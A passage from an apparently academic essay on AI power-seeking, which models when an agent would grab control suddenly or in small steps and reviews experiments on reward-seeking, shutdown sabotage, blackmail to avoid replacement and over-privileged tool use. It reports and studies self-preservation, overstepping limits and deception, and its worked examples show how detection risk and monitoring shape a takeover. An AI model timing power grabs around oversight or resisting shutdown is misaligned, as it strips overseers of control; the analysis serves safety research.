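*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tracks a related trait, reward-seeking, through a real training run. It defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. An agent that wants to please its grader behaves the same way as one that wants to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Both goals can therefore be training-compatible in Krakovna and Kramar's sense, and ordinary training results don't distinguish them.

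To separate them, Højmark and colleagues took checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two versions of each checkpoint on synthetic documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They gave each version a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

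| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap is more informative than the separate rates, because the documents themselves seem to have made the models think more about honesty. In a wider set of 14 coding evaluations with harmless style preferences, such as double quotes, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, while their response to other authorities' preferences changed comparatively little.

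The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. The effect did not appear. So this kind of training doesn't always increase reward-seeking, and the difference between the two models is still unexplained.

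Reward-seeking also differs from power-seeking. A model might want its grader's approval as an end in itself, or it might want approval in order to avoid modification, keep its options open or gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers both motives. Only the second motive resembles the instrumental reasoning behind the theorems, and an increase in reward-seeking doesn't show that this motive has become more common.

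The increase that they measured took place between checkpoints, while training was still changing the model, so it doesn't show reward-seeking growing after deployment.

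## Which added assumptions make acquisition gradual or sudden

Suppose training has produced an agent that plans ahead and prefers wider access than the company has given it. The theorems don't determine whether it would gain that access gradually or all at once, because they don't include the resources each attempt uses, the chance that an attempt fails, or what the agent could gain by waiting. Specifying these values determines the path, and fairly small changes to them can shift the agent from a series of small gains to a single large one.

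### Small gains and near-absolute power

Tarsney defines power as the range of lotteries open to an agent. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. "Randomly generated" means that the distribution of goals favours no outcome in advance, rules out no goals, and gives zero probability to indifference among all outcomes.

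Most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others, so neither set contains the other. Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking by power can predict choices uses such a trade-off. With ten possible outcomes, it works like this:

- Shield lets the agent strike out one outcome. Each of the other nine then has probability 1/9.
- Boost lets the agent raise one outcome to probability 3/12. Each of the other nine has probability 1/12.

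One group of agents values nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0. Shield gives them 1 and Boost gives them 11/12, so they choose Shield. A second group values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. Shield gives them 1/9 and Boost gives them 1/4, so they choose Boost. In both groups, every outcome is equally likely to be the exceptional one, so neither group breaks the rule against favouring outcomes in advance. Each group rules out some goals, but a distribution that rules out none can come as close to it as we like. A complete ranking must place Shield above, below or level with Boost, so at least one group's choices will contradict it.

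The company's agent may face choices like this every week. One permission might help it prevent a few bad outcomes, and another might help it bring about a few good ones.

The difficulty disappears when an agent can gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. Both groups value that at 1, the most any lottery can be worth to them. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries only slightly change the value of having them.

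This favours the threshold reading over the gradual one, in which each gain is small. But there is no prediction about small gains either way, so the agent might still take every one of them on the way to the threshold.

Tarsney also makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already good and for cases where seeking power has serious downsides. Suppose a failed attempt to seize absolute power is worth 0. An agent that values only one outcome and has Boost should try if its chance of success is above 1/4. An agent that dislikes only one outcome and has Shield already expects the maximum value, so it shouldn't try.

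He expects the argument to predict relatively little in a world with many strong actors, where nobody can hope for near-absolute power. Seeking power there carries great risks and closes off attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life. He leaves open how likely an agent would be to seek power if its chance of success were limited and failure would be very bad for it. Answering that requires assigning values to success, failure and staying put.

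### One attempt when the odds are good enough

Let the agent value its present situation at 0.6, successful control of the company's systems at 1 and failure at 0. If q is the chance of success, an attempt is worth

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q,

so it pays only if q is above 0.6.

Suppose that q starts at 0.30 and rises by one percentage point a week, perhaps because the agent is learning the company's systems. If the agent acts as soon as the odds favour it, an observer sees nothing for thirty weeks and then one attempt in week 31, even though the agent's goal has not changed.

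If the agent expects q to keep rising, it has a reason to wait longer. Count permanent success as 1, and let the agent discount each week by γ. An attempt now is worth q. Waiting a week and then trying is worth 0.6(1 − γ) + γ(q + 0.01), which is better as long as

q < 0.6 + 0.01γ/(1 − γ).

A more patient agent (one with a higher γ) waits longer. At γ = 0.9 the agent waits until q reaches 0.69, and at γ = 0.95 until it reaches 0.79. At γ = 0.99 the right-hand side is greater than 1, so the agent waits for as long as its chances keep improving.

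Waiting can also be dangerous for the agent. Suppose the company has a 2% chance each week of replacing the agent, and the agent values being replaced at 0. At γ = 0.99, never making an attempt is then worth only about 0.20, and the agent does best to try when q reaches 0.53. This happens in week 23, at odds the agent would have rejected if it had faced no risk of replacement.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, studies a case in which the odds never change. The agent earns r per step, and people shut it down with probability p at each step. It can instead "confront" them, which costs C once, always succeeds and removes the risk of shutdown for good. The two policies are worth

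- never confront: r/(1 − γ(1 − p))
- confront at once: γr/(1 − γ) − C

At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperating is worth about 50r and confronting is worth 99r − C, so the agent confronts if C is below about 49r. At γ = 0.9 and the same p, cooperating is worth 9.17r and confronting is worth 9r − C, so the agent cooperates even if C = 0.

As long as the agent in this model is running under human control, it is in the same state, so an optimal policy can prescribe the same action every time. The agent therefore confronts at the first opportunity or never. For it to seize control suddenly after a long quiet period, something would have to change, such as the odds of success, the penalty for confronting, the risk of shutdown or what the agent knows. The model can't produce a gradual gain in power either, because the only way to gain control in it is a single action.

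*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a power grab triggered by crossing a threshold a "treacherous turn" and contrasts it with gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control without any single decisive moment.

An agent's overseers may act first. Saklakov argues that if an agent loses nothing by confronting its overseers, and both sides know it, no peaceful equilibrium is stable, because a rational overseer would shut the agent down in advance. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about an AI whose bargaining power will grow. The more independent people expect it to become, the more reason they have to halt it. An agent that expects this reaction has reason to hide how quickly its chances are improving, and not to wait too long.

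### Ten small steps

Now suppose the agent can gain the same control over the company's systems in ten small steps. Each step has an independent 2% chance that somebody notices, in which case the agent fails completely. All ten steps succeed with probability 0.98^10, or about 0.82. With a 5% chance per step, the probability is 0.95^10, or about 0.60.

The alternative is one attempt with a 0.7 chance of success. Leaving aside the time that the steps take, the agent's choice depends on the risk per step:

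| Risk per step | Chance that all ten succeed | Better than one attempt at 0.7? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | yes |
| 2% | 0.82 | yes |
| 3.5% | 0.70 | about equal |
| 5% | 0.60 | no |

The agent has the same goal in every row. If the company raises the risk per step from 2% to 5% by improving its monitoring, the agent switches from a gradual climb to a grab. To make it do neither, the company would also have to reduce the chance of a successful grab to below 0.6.

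Gaining power in 52 weekly steps, as in the forecast, is harder to justify. With a 2% risk per step, this approach succeeds only about 35% of the time. It is more likely to succeed than the single attempt only if the risk per step is below about 0.7%.

Taking power in small steps is much safer than taking it all at once only when reviewers scrutinize large requests disproportionately. Suppose that taking everything at once has a 30% chance of discovery, and that an agent instead takes it in ten equal steps. If the risk is proportional to the size of the step, each step has a 3% risk and all ten succeed with probability 0.74, hardly better than the 0.7 for taking everything at once. If the risk grows with the square of the size, each step has only a 0.3% risk and all ten succeed with probability 0.97. If every request triggers the same review regardless of size, each step has a 30% risk and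 all ten succeed with probability below 0.03, which is far worse than taking everything at once.

The penalty matters as well. Suppose that when the company notices a small step, it takes back what the agent gained and lets it carry on as before, which is worth 0.6. At a 5% risk per step, the climb is then worth

0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.84,

and it beats a single attempt whose failure is final. Forgiving small violations while punishing large ones therefore favours gradual accumulation.

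Routine work can also give an agent some power without the agent choosing to seek it. If each step has a 5% chance of failure, the agent prefers the single attempt to starting a ten-step path. But if routine work has already taken it through the first five steps, the remaining five succeed with probability 0.77, and the agent does better to continue gradually. Two copies of the same agent could therefore take different paths because one started with more permissions.

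### Waiting to learn

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows its chance of success. If it is unsure of that chance and can't undo an attempt, it may do better to wait, even when its average chance of success isn't improving.

Economists worked this out for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered development that nobody can reverse and whose consequences will become clearer later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a version with two periods. The owner can develop a tract of land now or preserve it and decide again once the benefits are known. The advantage of keeping the second choice open is

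E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]),

where D and P are the later benefits of development and preservation. This "option value" is never negative, because choosing after learning is at least as good as choosing on the average. It doesn't require the owner to dislike risk.

For the company's agent, suppose that oversight is equally likely to be weak or strong. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 if oversight is weak and 0.5 if it is strong, so the average is 0.7. An attempt now is worth 0.7, which is better than the present situation at 0.6. If the agent will find out next week which kind of oversight it faces, it can wait, attempt only if oversight is weak, and otherwise stay put. That is worth

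0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

The option value is 0.05. The agent should wait unless it is so impatient that γ is below 2/3.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applies the same idea to a firm deciding when to build a factory. The firm should sometimes postpone an investment that would already be profitable on average. Fisher shows that Dixit and Pindyck's option value is formally equivalent to the one from environmental economics. In simulations for *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), McDonald and Siegel found that, for reasonable parameter values, a firm should wait until an irreversible project's benefits are twice its cost. A firm following such a rule invests nothing for a long time and then makes the whole investment at once.

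This argument for waiting depends on how the agent learns. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that in Arrow and Fisher's setting, information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. But an agent that can learn about oversight only by testing it gains nothing by waiting. Suppose that taking one server would reveal whether oversight is weak, but the test itself has a 4% chance of ending in failure. The test is worth 0.96 × 0.75 = 0.72, slightly more than an immediate attempt, so the agent takes one server and then either takes everything or stops. If the risk is 10%, the test is worth only 0.675, so the agent skips it.

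An acquisition that cannot be undone is also different from one that must be made all at once. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* highlights this distinction in the investment literature. If the agent can return a server without penalty, it loses little by taking one now, so it has less reason to wait. If it can take servers one at a time but never return them, it may still delay each one. A long wait followed by a large jump is most likely when the acquisition cannot be undone and must be made all at once.

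### Resources that produce more resources

Resources that produce more resources can also affect how acquisition proceeds. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) divides a model universe into regions, each with its own state. At each step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions, and the amount it assigns to a region determines which actions it can take there. Those actions may use up resources or yield new ones for the next step. The agent's goal is to maximize the total value of the regions in the final state.

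They call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it always returns the resources it uses and at some point yields extra. Solar panels are their example, since they take energy to build and later repay it. Three theorems follow:

1. If the agent doesn't care about a region, and a cheap lunch there uses only resources that some optimal strategy leaves spare, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
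2. If those resources would also make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
3. The second result still holds if the agent cares about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

For example, if a region's state can change the agent's total by at most 5 and its resources would add 8 elsewhere, the agent takes the resources. If they would add only 3, the third theorem doesn't apply.

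Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", where each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, and spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible at the end, with some regions weighted more than others. If a region has no weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent burns every bit in that region except perhaps one. If two were left and a 0 remained elsewhere, it could burn one of them and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1.

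The process looks gradual because the agent can burn at most one bit per region per step, so stripping a region of 1,000 bits takes at least 999 steps. If the rules let it burn any number at once, the agent would still strip the region, by the same argument, but it could do so in one step. It could also do nothing for a thousand steps before it began, because only the final state counts and the agent decides when to stop.

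A fixed deadline would change this if resources multiplied. Suppose each server earns enough every week to buy a tenth of another server. An agent that starts with one server and reinvests everything has about 12 after 26 weeks and 142 after 52. If it starts reinvesting ten weeks late, it ends the year with about 55, so it has a reason to begin early. Its holdings grow smoothly, but it gains more than 90% of its final total in the second half of the year. Someone who checked the total only every six months might call that a sudden jump.

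The model also allows an agent's behavior to change at a threshold of power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect agents to trade and cooperate with people as long as this yields more than taking resources by force, so an agent would switch if its power grew enough to make force more productive. They acknowledge that the model isn't suited to working out when an agent with limited abilities would start behaving this way.

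### Thorstad's criticism of the resource model

Thorstad finds the first two theorems plausible but unsurprising, because an agent that cares nothing for people will not treat them well. The argument for catastrophe needs to cover agents that do care. The third theorem covers them, but it establishes only that an agent will sometimes move resources from one place to another when this does more good by its own standards, as most decision-makers sometimes should. A trade-off large enough to disempower humanity permanently would be alarming, but none of the theorems shows that one is likely.

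Thorstad adds that in the Bit Universe somebody has to choose the weight on the region where people live, and designers could make it large. The agent would then move resources into that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already argued that a large weight wouldn't make people safe, because the agent would fill their region with 1s whether or not they wanted them. Thorstad replies that this relies on claims about human preferences that the theorems don't establish. He is right about the theorems, but giving people's region a large weight is still a poor substitute for caring about what they want.

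In Thorstad's presentation, the agent adds up the value of the universe over every time step, whereas in the original model only the final state counts. A bit that becomes a 1 earlier therefore counts for longer in Thorstad's version, which gives the agent a reason to act quickly that it lacks in the original.

Thorstad suggests several fixes, and some of them would change how the agent gains power without stopping it. One is to have the agent ignore any act that people would probably judge catastrophic. This would rule out a sudden grab for power but might allow each of ten small steps. Another is to make the agent averse to risk. Suppose it gives a chance q of success the weight q². One attempt at 0.7 is then worth 0.49, which is less than the 0.6 it already has, but ten steps with a 2% risk each are worth 0.67, so the agent refuses the single attempt and gains power gradually.

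### Turnpikes

Economics has theorems about whole paths of accumulation, including those of turnpike theory. Turner and colleagues mention this theory in one sentence of their related-work section, citing a 1976 review by Lionel McKenzie, but they don't use it in their proofs.

A turnpike is a fast toll road. A driver on a long trip does best to get onto it quickly and leave it near the destination, even if this adds some distance. In the economic version, a planner starts with one amount of capital and must finish with another. Given enough time, the best plan moves quickly towards an efficient path, stays near it for most of the period and leaves it only towards the end.

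Suppose the company's agent gets 10√k units of useful work a week from k servers, and running them uses k units. The net benefit is greatest at 25 servers. The agent starts with none, can add or return five a week, and has to return them all by the end of the year. It reaches 25 in five weeks, stays there for about forty, and returns them in the last five. If the job lasted ten years, the climb would still take five weeks.

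The result resembles instrumental convergence because planners who want to finish with quite different amounts of capital follow the same path in the middle. But that shared path need not keep rising. In the example it is flat, because extra servers become less useful while their running costs don't fall. In an economy that can reinvest its output without running into such limits, the path may rise steadily. Anyone using the theory to support the weekly forecast would have to show that the agent's resources behave like capital in a growing economy.

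### Goals that can be satisfied

Some goals require only a limited amount of power. Suppose an agent needs ten servers, has eight, and values its position at 0.8. It could try to seize a thousand servers, which it would value at 1, but if it failed it would lose everything, which it would value at 0. The attempt is better than keeping the eight servers only if the chance of success is above 80%. For another agent, whose satisfaction rises in proportion to its servers up to a thousand, eight servers are worth only 0.008, so the same attempt is better at any chance above 0.8%.

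Once the first agent has its ten servers, it has no reason to take an eleventh. A satiable goal therefore stops gradual accumulation as long as the agent is confident it will get what it wants.

An agent with a limited goal may still want more certainty, though. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes the argument that an AI that dominated humanity could pursue any final goal without human interference. Suppose the agent's task has a 99% chance of succeeding if it leaves things as they are, is certain to succeed if it takes control, and is certain to fail if it tries to take control and fails. Trying to take control then improves the task's chances only if the attempt is more than 99% likely to work. That condition is demanding, but a far more capable agent might meet it. Limiting an agent's goal therefore protects better against slow accumulation and risky gambles than against a takeover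 that is almost certain to work.

### Carlsmith's conditions

In a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power in unintended ways, Joe Carlsmith sets out the conditions that would have to hold for any of these calculations to describe a real agent.

- Agency: the agent makes plans, acts on them and sticks to them, and the plans it considers include going rogue.
- Motivation: the agent cares about the consequences of its actions, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it.
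- Incentives: given everything else it cares about, going rogue is better by its own standards than its best alternative.

Carlsmith thinks developers will probably build agents that meet the conditions on agency and motivation, or come close, because useful assistants need to plan and carry out long tasks. He finds the case for the incentives much less clear.

He divides the incentives into several parts, including how satisfied the agent is without going rogue, how much it wants the power on offer, how likely it is to succeed and how much it would mind failing. In the threshold example, the agent's satisfaction without going rogue is 0.6, the value of success is 1 and the value of failure is 0.

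Carlsmith also includes inhibition, which is how much the agent dislikes what it would have to do along the way. This can reverse the comparison between ten steps and one. Suppose each rule the agent breaks lowers the value of the outcome by 0.03. A single attempt with a 70% chance of success is then worth 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.67. With a 2% risk of failure per step, the agent taking ten steps breaks about nine rules on average, so that route is worth about 0.82 − 0.27 = 0.55, and the agent prefers the single attempt. If it minded only large breaches, it would prefer the ten steps.

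These details matter much less if taking power is easy. Carlsmith points out that an agent that is almost certain to succeed hardly needs to worry about failure. If it also has many ways to succeed, it can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. Then it only needs to see some advantage in taking over. A sudden grab is easiest to predict in this situation, which is close to Tarsney's case of near-absolute power.

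But Carlsmith doubts that the first superintelligent agent would necessarily be in that position. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, and some might be helping to guard it. Even with many strong actors, people could still be in danger because several AI systems could coordinate. Those systems would have a reason to wait until enough of them could act together, so acquisition would again look like a long quiet period followed by a sudden grab for power.

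They could also go rogue independently, at different times. Carlsmith notes that longer intervals between these events give people more time to notice one and correct it before the next. Staggered events would also make sudden acquisition look gradual in the total. If fifty agents each seized power once, each in a different week, their combined power would rise a little every week for most of a year.

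## Testing the three readings on trained agents

To distinguish gradual accumulation from a sudden grab, an experiment has to track each agent separately and record what the agent holds after every step. Most experiments on power-seeking in trained agents record only a single choice or a total at the end of the run.

### A year in a simulated office

Suppose the company gives its software agent a simulated office with 52 weeks of support tickets and 52 spare servers. Each week the agent can request any number of the remaining servers, and it keeps what it gets. A program logs what the agent holds, what it requests, what it could have requested and what each request costs. The log has to include the options the agent turned down because, if the office offered only one server a week, every agent that wanted servers would collect them one at a time.

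Two figures describe how an agent's gains are spread over the year: the largest weekly gain as a share of the year's total, and the week in which the agent reaches half of that total. For an agent that takes one server every week, the figures are about 2% and week 26. For an agent that takes all 52 servers in week 40, they are 100% and week 40. The tester should calculate both figures for each run before averaging, because the average of many runs with jumps in different weeks can look like steady growth.

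The test also needs a control office, where one server handles all the tickets and extra servers do nothing. An agent that requests a server in a random half of the weeks ends the year with about 26, which can look like deliberate accumulation. It would collect just as many in the control office. Servers collected in the control office still count as accumulation, but they are better evidence for Turner's acquisitive habits than for instrumental reasoning.

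The tester can then change one feature at a time:

| Change to the office | If accumulation is gradual | If a threshold triggers a grab |
|---|---|---|
| None | Small requests all year | Few requests, then most servers at once |
| Monitoring stops in week 20, not week 40 | Timing hardly changes | The jump moves to about week 20 |
| The job ends in week 10 | Small requests for up to ten weeks | No jump, if the trigger would have come later |
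| Every request carries a fixed fee | Requests stay small | The agent pays the fee once |

If an agent responded to the fee by making a few large requests, that would be evidence against the gradual reading. It would also show how much costs determine whether an agent gains power in small or large steps.

The experiment can show why it is plausible that the theorems imply nothing about the curve's shape, though no curve could refute that view. If adding a fee turns a gradual rise into a jump while the agent's possible end points stay the same, something the theorems leave out determined the shape.

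The number of options is the only feature the theorems directly address. Suppose a tester randomly assigns each agent one of ten permanent jobs to aim for, and nine of the jobs require servers. Getting servers then helps about nine in ten agents. With one job of each kind, it helps only about half. Changing the mix of jobs changes how many agents should acquire servers, but not when they acquire them or how many they take at a time.

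### Other reasons for a rising curve

Some benchmarks make acquisition the agent's task. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave language models a simulated vending machine to run and scored them by net worth. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) judges agents by their accumulated balance. A rising balance in these simulations shows that the agent can do what its instructions require. A falling balance may come from mistakes rather than modest aims. The models of early 2025 sometimes wrongly believed that an order had arrived, then went off on tangents or abandoned the business.

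These scores are also mostly recorded at the end of a run. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and that some newer evaluations add rates of progress or trace gains and losses to particular actions. Those measurements would be enough to reconstruct an agent's path, but the path would track the profit the agent was assigned to make.

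Imitation is harder to rule out. People often grant phone apps more permissions than they need, out of habit or because they don't understand the request. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) examines how AI agents that operate phones respond to permission pop-ups, and suggests that agents trained on human data might pick up similar biases. An agent that taps "Allow" every week would gain access step by step even if it had no use for it. The control office would show that the agent had no use for the access, but not where the habit came from.

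Finally, the prompt itself can produce the behavior being tested. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) reports 570 simulations of 13 rounds each. Its standard prompt makes survival the agent's primary goal and tells the agent to maintain its "personal power", so an agent that hoards power may only be following instructions.

### Points in a story, answers on a page

In 2023, Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark built from text-based games in which an agent makes choices to move through a story. They found that agents maximising the games' rewards tended to deceive and seek power, and that simple interventions improved their behaviour.

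*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes the power score as covering physical energy, money, influence on well-being and social influence. Each scene has a value for each of the four. The score is the sum of these values over all the scenes in a playthrough, averaged over playthroughs.

The benchmark adds up the scenes, so its score measures the total at the end without showing when the agent gained power. Someone with the playthroughs could use the labels on individual scenes to graph a running total, but that curve would still partly reflect the game's story. If a writer puts a throne in scene 30 and the game awards points for taking it, an agent that maximises points will gain power suddenly in scene 30.

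*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by He, Li and colleagues, moved from games to written scenarios. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. A second model judges whether each response expresses the relevant kind of reasoning. The benchmark therefore measures one written choice per task, not whether a model actually acquires resources such as a server to copy itself to.

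Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran the same 76 tasks on 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model. The share of responses that the judge flagged was:

- 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers
- 38.2% after it had trained on pairs of better and worse answers
- 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers
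- 11.8% at the end of that training

Someone forecasting from the results up to step 200 would have expected more of this behaviour, but the final model showed less of it than the first. The height of the peak is doubtful because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at that checkpoint. In a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the rate also fell, from 35.5% after the first stage to 22.4% at the end.

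This is a path through training, like the rise in reward-seeking across o3's checkpoints, and not a path through deployment.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that researchers often use refusal to shut down as a proxy for power-seeking. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut the machine down. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown.

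Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, report how the interpretability team at Google DeepMind built a similar environment to find out why. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions:

| Version | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in the initial instructions | 7% |
| Instructions to allow shutdown | 84% |
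| Instructions that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The original instructions, with shutdown after the task | 100% |

Anything except immediately requesting the next problem counted as a failure to comply. The 93% in the first row therefore includes runs in which the model only tried to save its results or submit them early. In the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each.

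Each run measures one choice. The last row is the most useful because a model that wanted to survive for its own sake would still have a reason to resist after finishing the task, while a model that only wanted to finish would not. But a weak preference for survival that instructions easily override would fit every row of the table, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't rule it out. Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it, which makes such a preference slightly more plausible.

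In a third of the non-compliant runs without a warning, Gemini's output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Fewer runs were non-compliant when Gemini had been instructed to allow shutdown, but 89% of those raised the same possibility. This makes the results even harder to interpret, because a model that treats the task as an escape room may disable the shutdown script as a way to solve the puzzle.

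In the comments on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, a critic argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what instrumental convergence predicts. On this view, the agent doesn't need a lasting wish to survive, because in each new session it can work out again that staying on helps it achieve its current goal. One of the investigators called this "narrow" instrumental convergence and distinguished it from a general tendency towards self-preservation that training might produce. The investigator was less worried about the narrow kind, because developers who can set an agent's goal in words can also tell it which constraints take priority.

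The distinction matters less for the weekly forecast than it first appears. A narrow reason to acquire servers ends with the task, but the company's support tickets keep coming, so such a reason could last all year.

Another commenter cited Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments (2025), where most models used blackmail to avoid replacement even without an explicit goal, and even when the replacement had the same aims. A wish to finish an assigned task poorly explains that result. Anthropic's researchers suspected a combination of self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up. These experiments, too, measured a single decision under threat.

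### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the closest existing experiment to the control office. It tested ten models on seven office tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or submitting a computing job before a deadline. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, for instance moving credits from another team. The researchers ran every model three times on each task under each of eight conditions. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1%).

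Four of the conditions isolate why:

| The shortcut | The official route | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, useful | Open | 1.9% |
| Permitted, useful | Open | 8.1% |
| Permitted, useless | Open | 0.5% |
| Forbidden, useful | Blocked | 17.6% |

With permission held fixed, the agents almost never took the shortcut when it wasn't useful. This is good evidence that usefulness causes some of the behaviour. Telling the agents that success was critical didn't change how often they took the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues add that such behaviour doesn't by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis, because they observed actions and not goals.

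Their score measures one choice, whether an agent took the shortcut. One transcript also shows how much an agent took. With the official route blocked and the budget 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 transferred exactly 500 credits from another team. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished. An agent building up credits for later would have had a reason to take more than 500, but one transfer can't establish a pattern.

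The risk of taking a shortcut varies greatly between models. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. If every agent had the baseline 1.9% chance of taking a shortcut each week, independent of other weeks, about 63% would take at least one in a year. That figure may be far too high for most agents and too low for a few. We also can't learn from short runs whether an agent that has taken one shortcut is more likely to take another.

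*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to recording a path. Each of its 544 scenarios offers six tools, all of which can complete the task. Three have ordinary permissions and three have much broader ones, such as direct write access to a database. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, and the agent has up to five turns. Six of the eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30% of scenarios before trying all the ordinary ones.

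GPT-5.2 first called a broad tool without trying an ordinary one in 5 scenarios, after trying one in 13, and after trying two in 35. Failure triggers this switch, so although it looks like a threshold, it differs from a threshold-triggered power grab, in which the agent waits until it is likely to succeed.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, confirmed the role of tool failures by testing the models without them. When every tool worked immediately, Qwen3-8B used a broad tool in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. With the temporary errors, they turned to one too early in 56.6% and 63.4% of scenarios, respectively.

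They also labelled each tool with a privilege cost from 1 to 10. For DeepSeek-v3.2, the share of scenarios in which it used a broad tool too early fell from 18.6% to 5.7%. But the share in which it used one at any point rose from 62.9% to 71.3%, because it now tried all the ordinary tools first and then escalated. In this case the label mostly changed the timing, though the first measure alone would suggest that it had restrained the model. Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege lowered the share of scenarios in which the model used a broad tool at any point to 51.3%.

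Neither of these experiments lets an agent accumulate anything. All six tools are available from the start, and an agent still has the same six after using a database administrator's tool. The agent also pays nothing, because the cost is only a label. To measure accumulation, an experimenter would have to let agents keep the broader access and charge them for it.

### Agents that gather energy

Simulated societies do let agents keep what they gather. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid with patches of energy. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and an agent with none left dies. Agents can also share energy, attack each other to steal it, or use 150 units to create offspring. The prompts include these rules but no instruction to survive.

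The researchers recorded energy levels and actions at every step, so they measured the agents' paths directly. In runs of 1,000 steps, agents based on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, as if they had a goal they could satisfy. Agents based on GPT-4o kept exploring, but this is not evidence of endless accumulation, because an agent can explore without gathering more energy.

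The rules of this world also affect how an agent's energy changes over time. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o-mini, most agents reproduced soon after they had enough energy, while a sizeable minority first built up larger reserves. For an agent in the majority, energy rises to about 150 units, drops when it reproduces, and rises again. If the researchers had set the energy needed to reproduce at 15 units, the agent's energy would have risen and fallen in much smaller waves.

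Energy is useful in every version of the simulation, so the results can't distinguish the pursuit of power from the need to eat. Wording also had a large effect. In trials with two starving agents and no other source of energy, GPT-4o attacked 83.3% of the time, but only 16.7% of the time when the prompt described the situation as a game. All the percentages for these trials are multiples of one sixth, so there may have been only six trials per condition.

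In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used prompts to strengthen or weaken agents' values, such as benevolence and power. The 25 agents lived in a community with three shared factories and needed resources every day. The researchers used GPT-5 to count seven kinds of behaviour in the logs, including betrayal, deception and power-seeking. Strengthening the value of power correlated with more betrayal (0.87), and weakening it correlated with less (−0.87). The study reports the population daily, but gives only a total per run for each behaviour. The results show that agents respond to values in their prompts, but not whether agents with other goals come to seek power.

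### A measurement without trained agents

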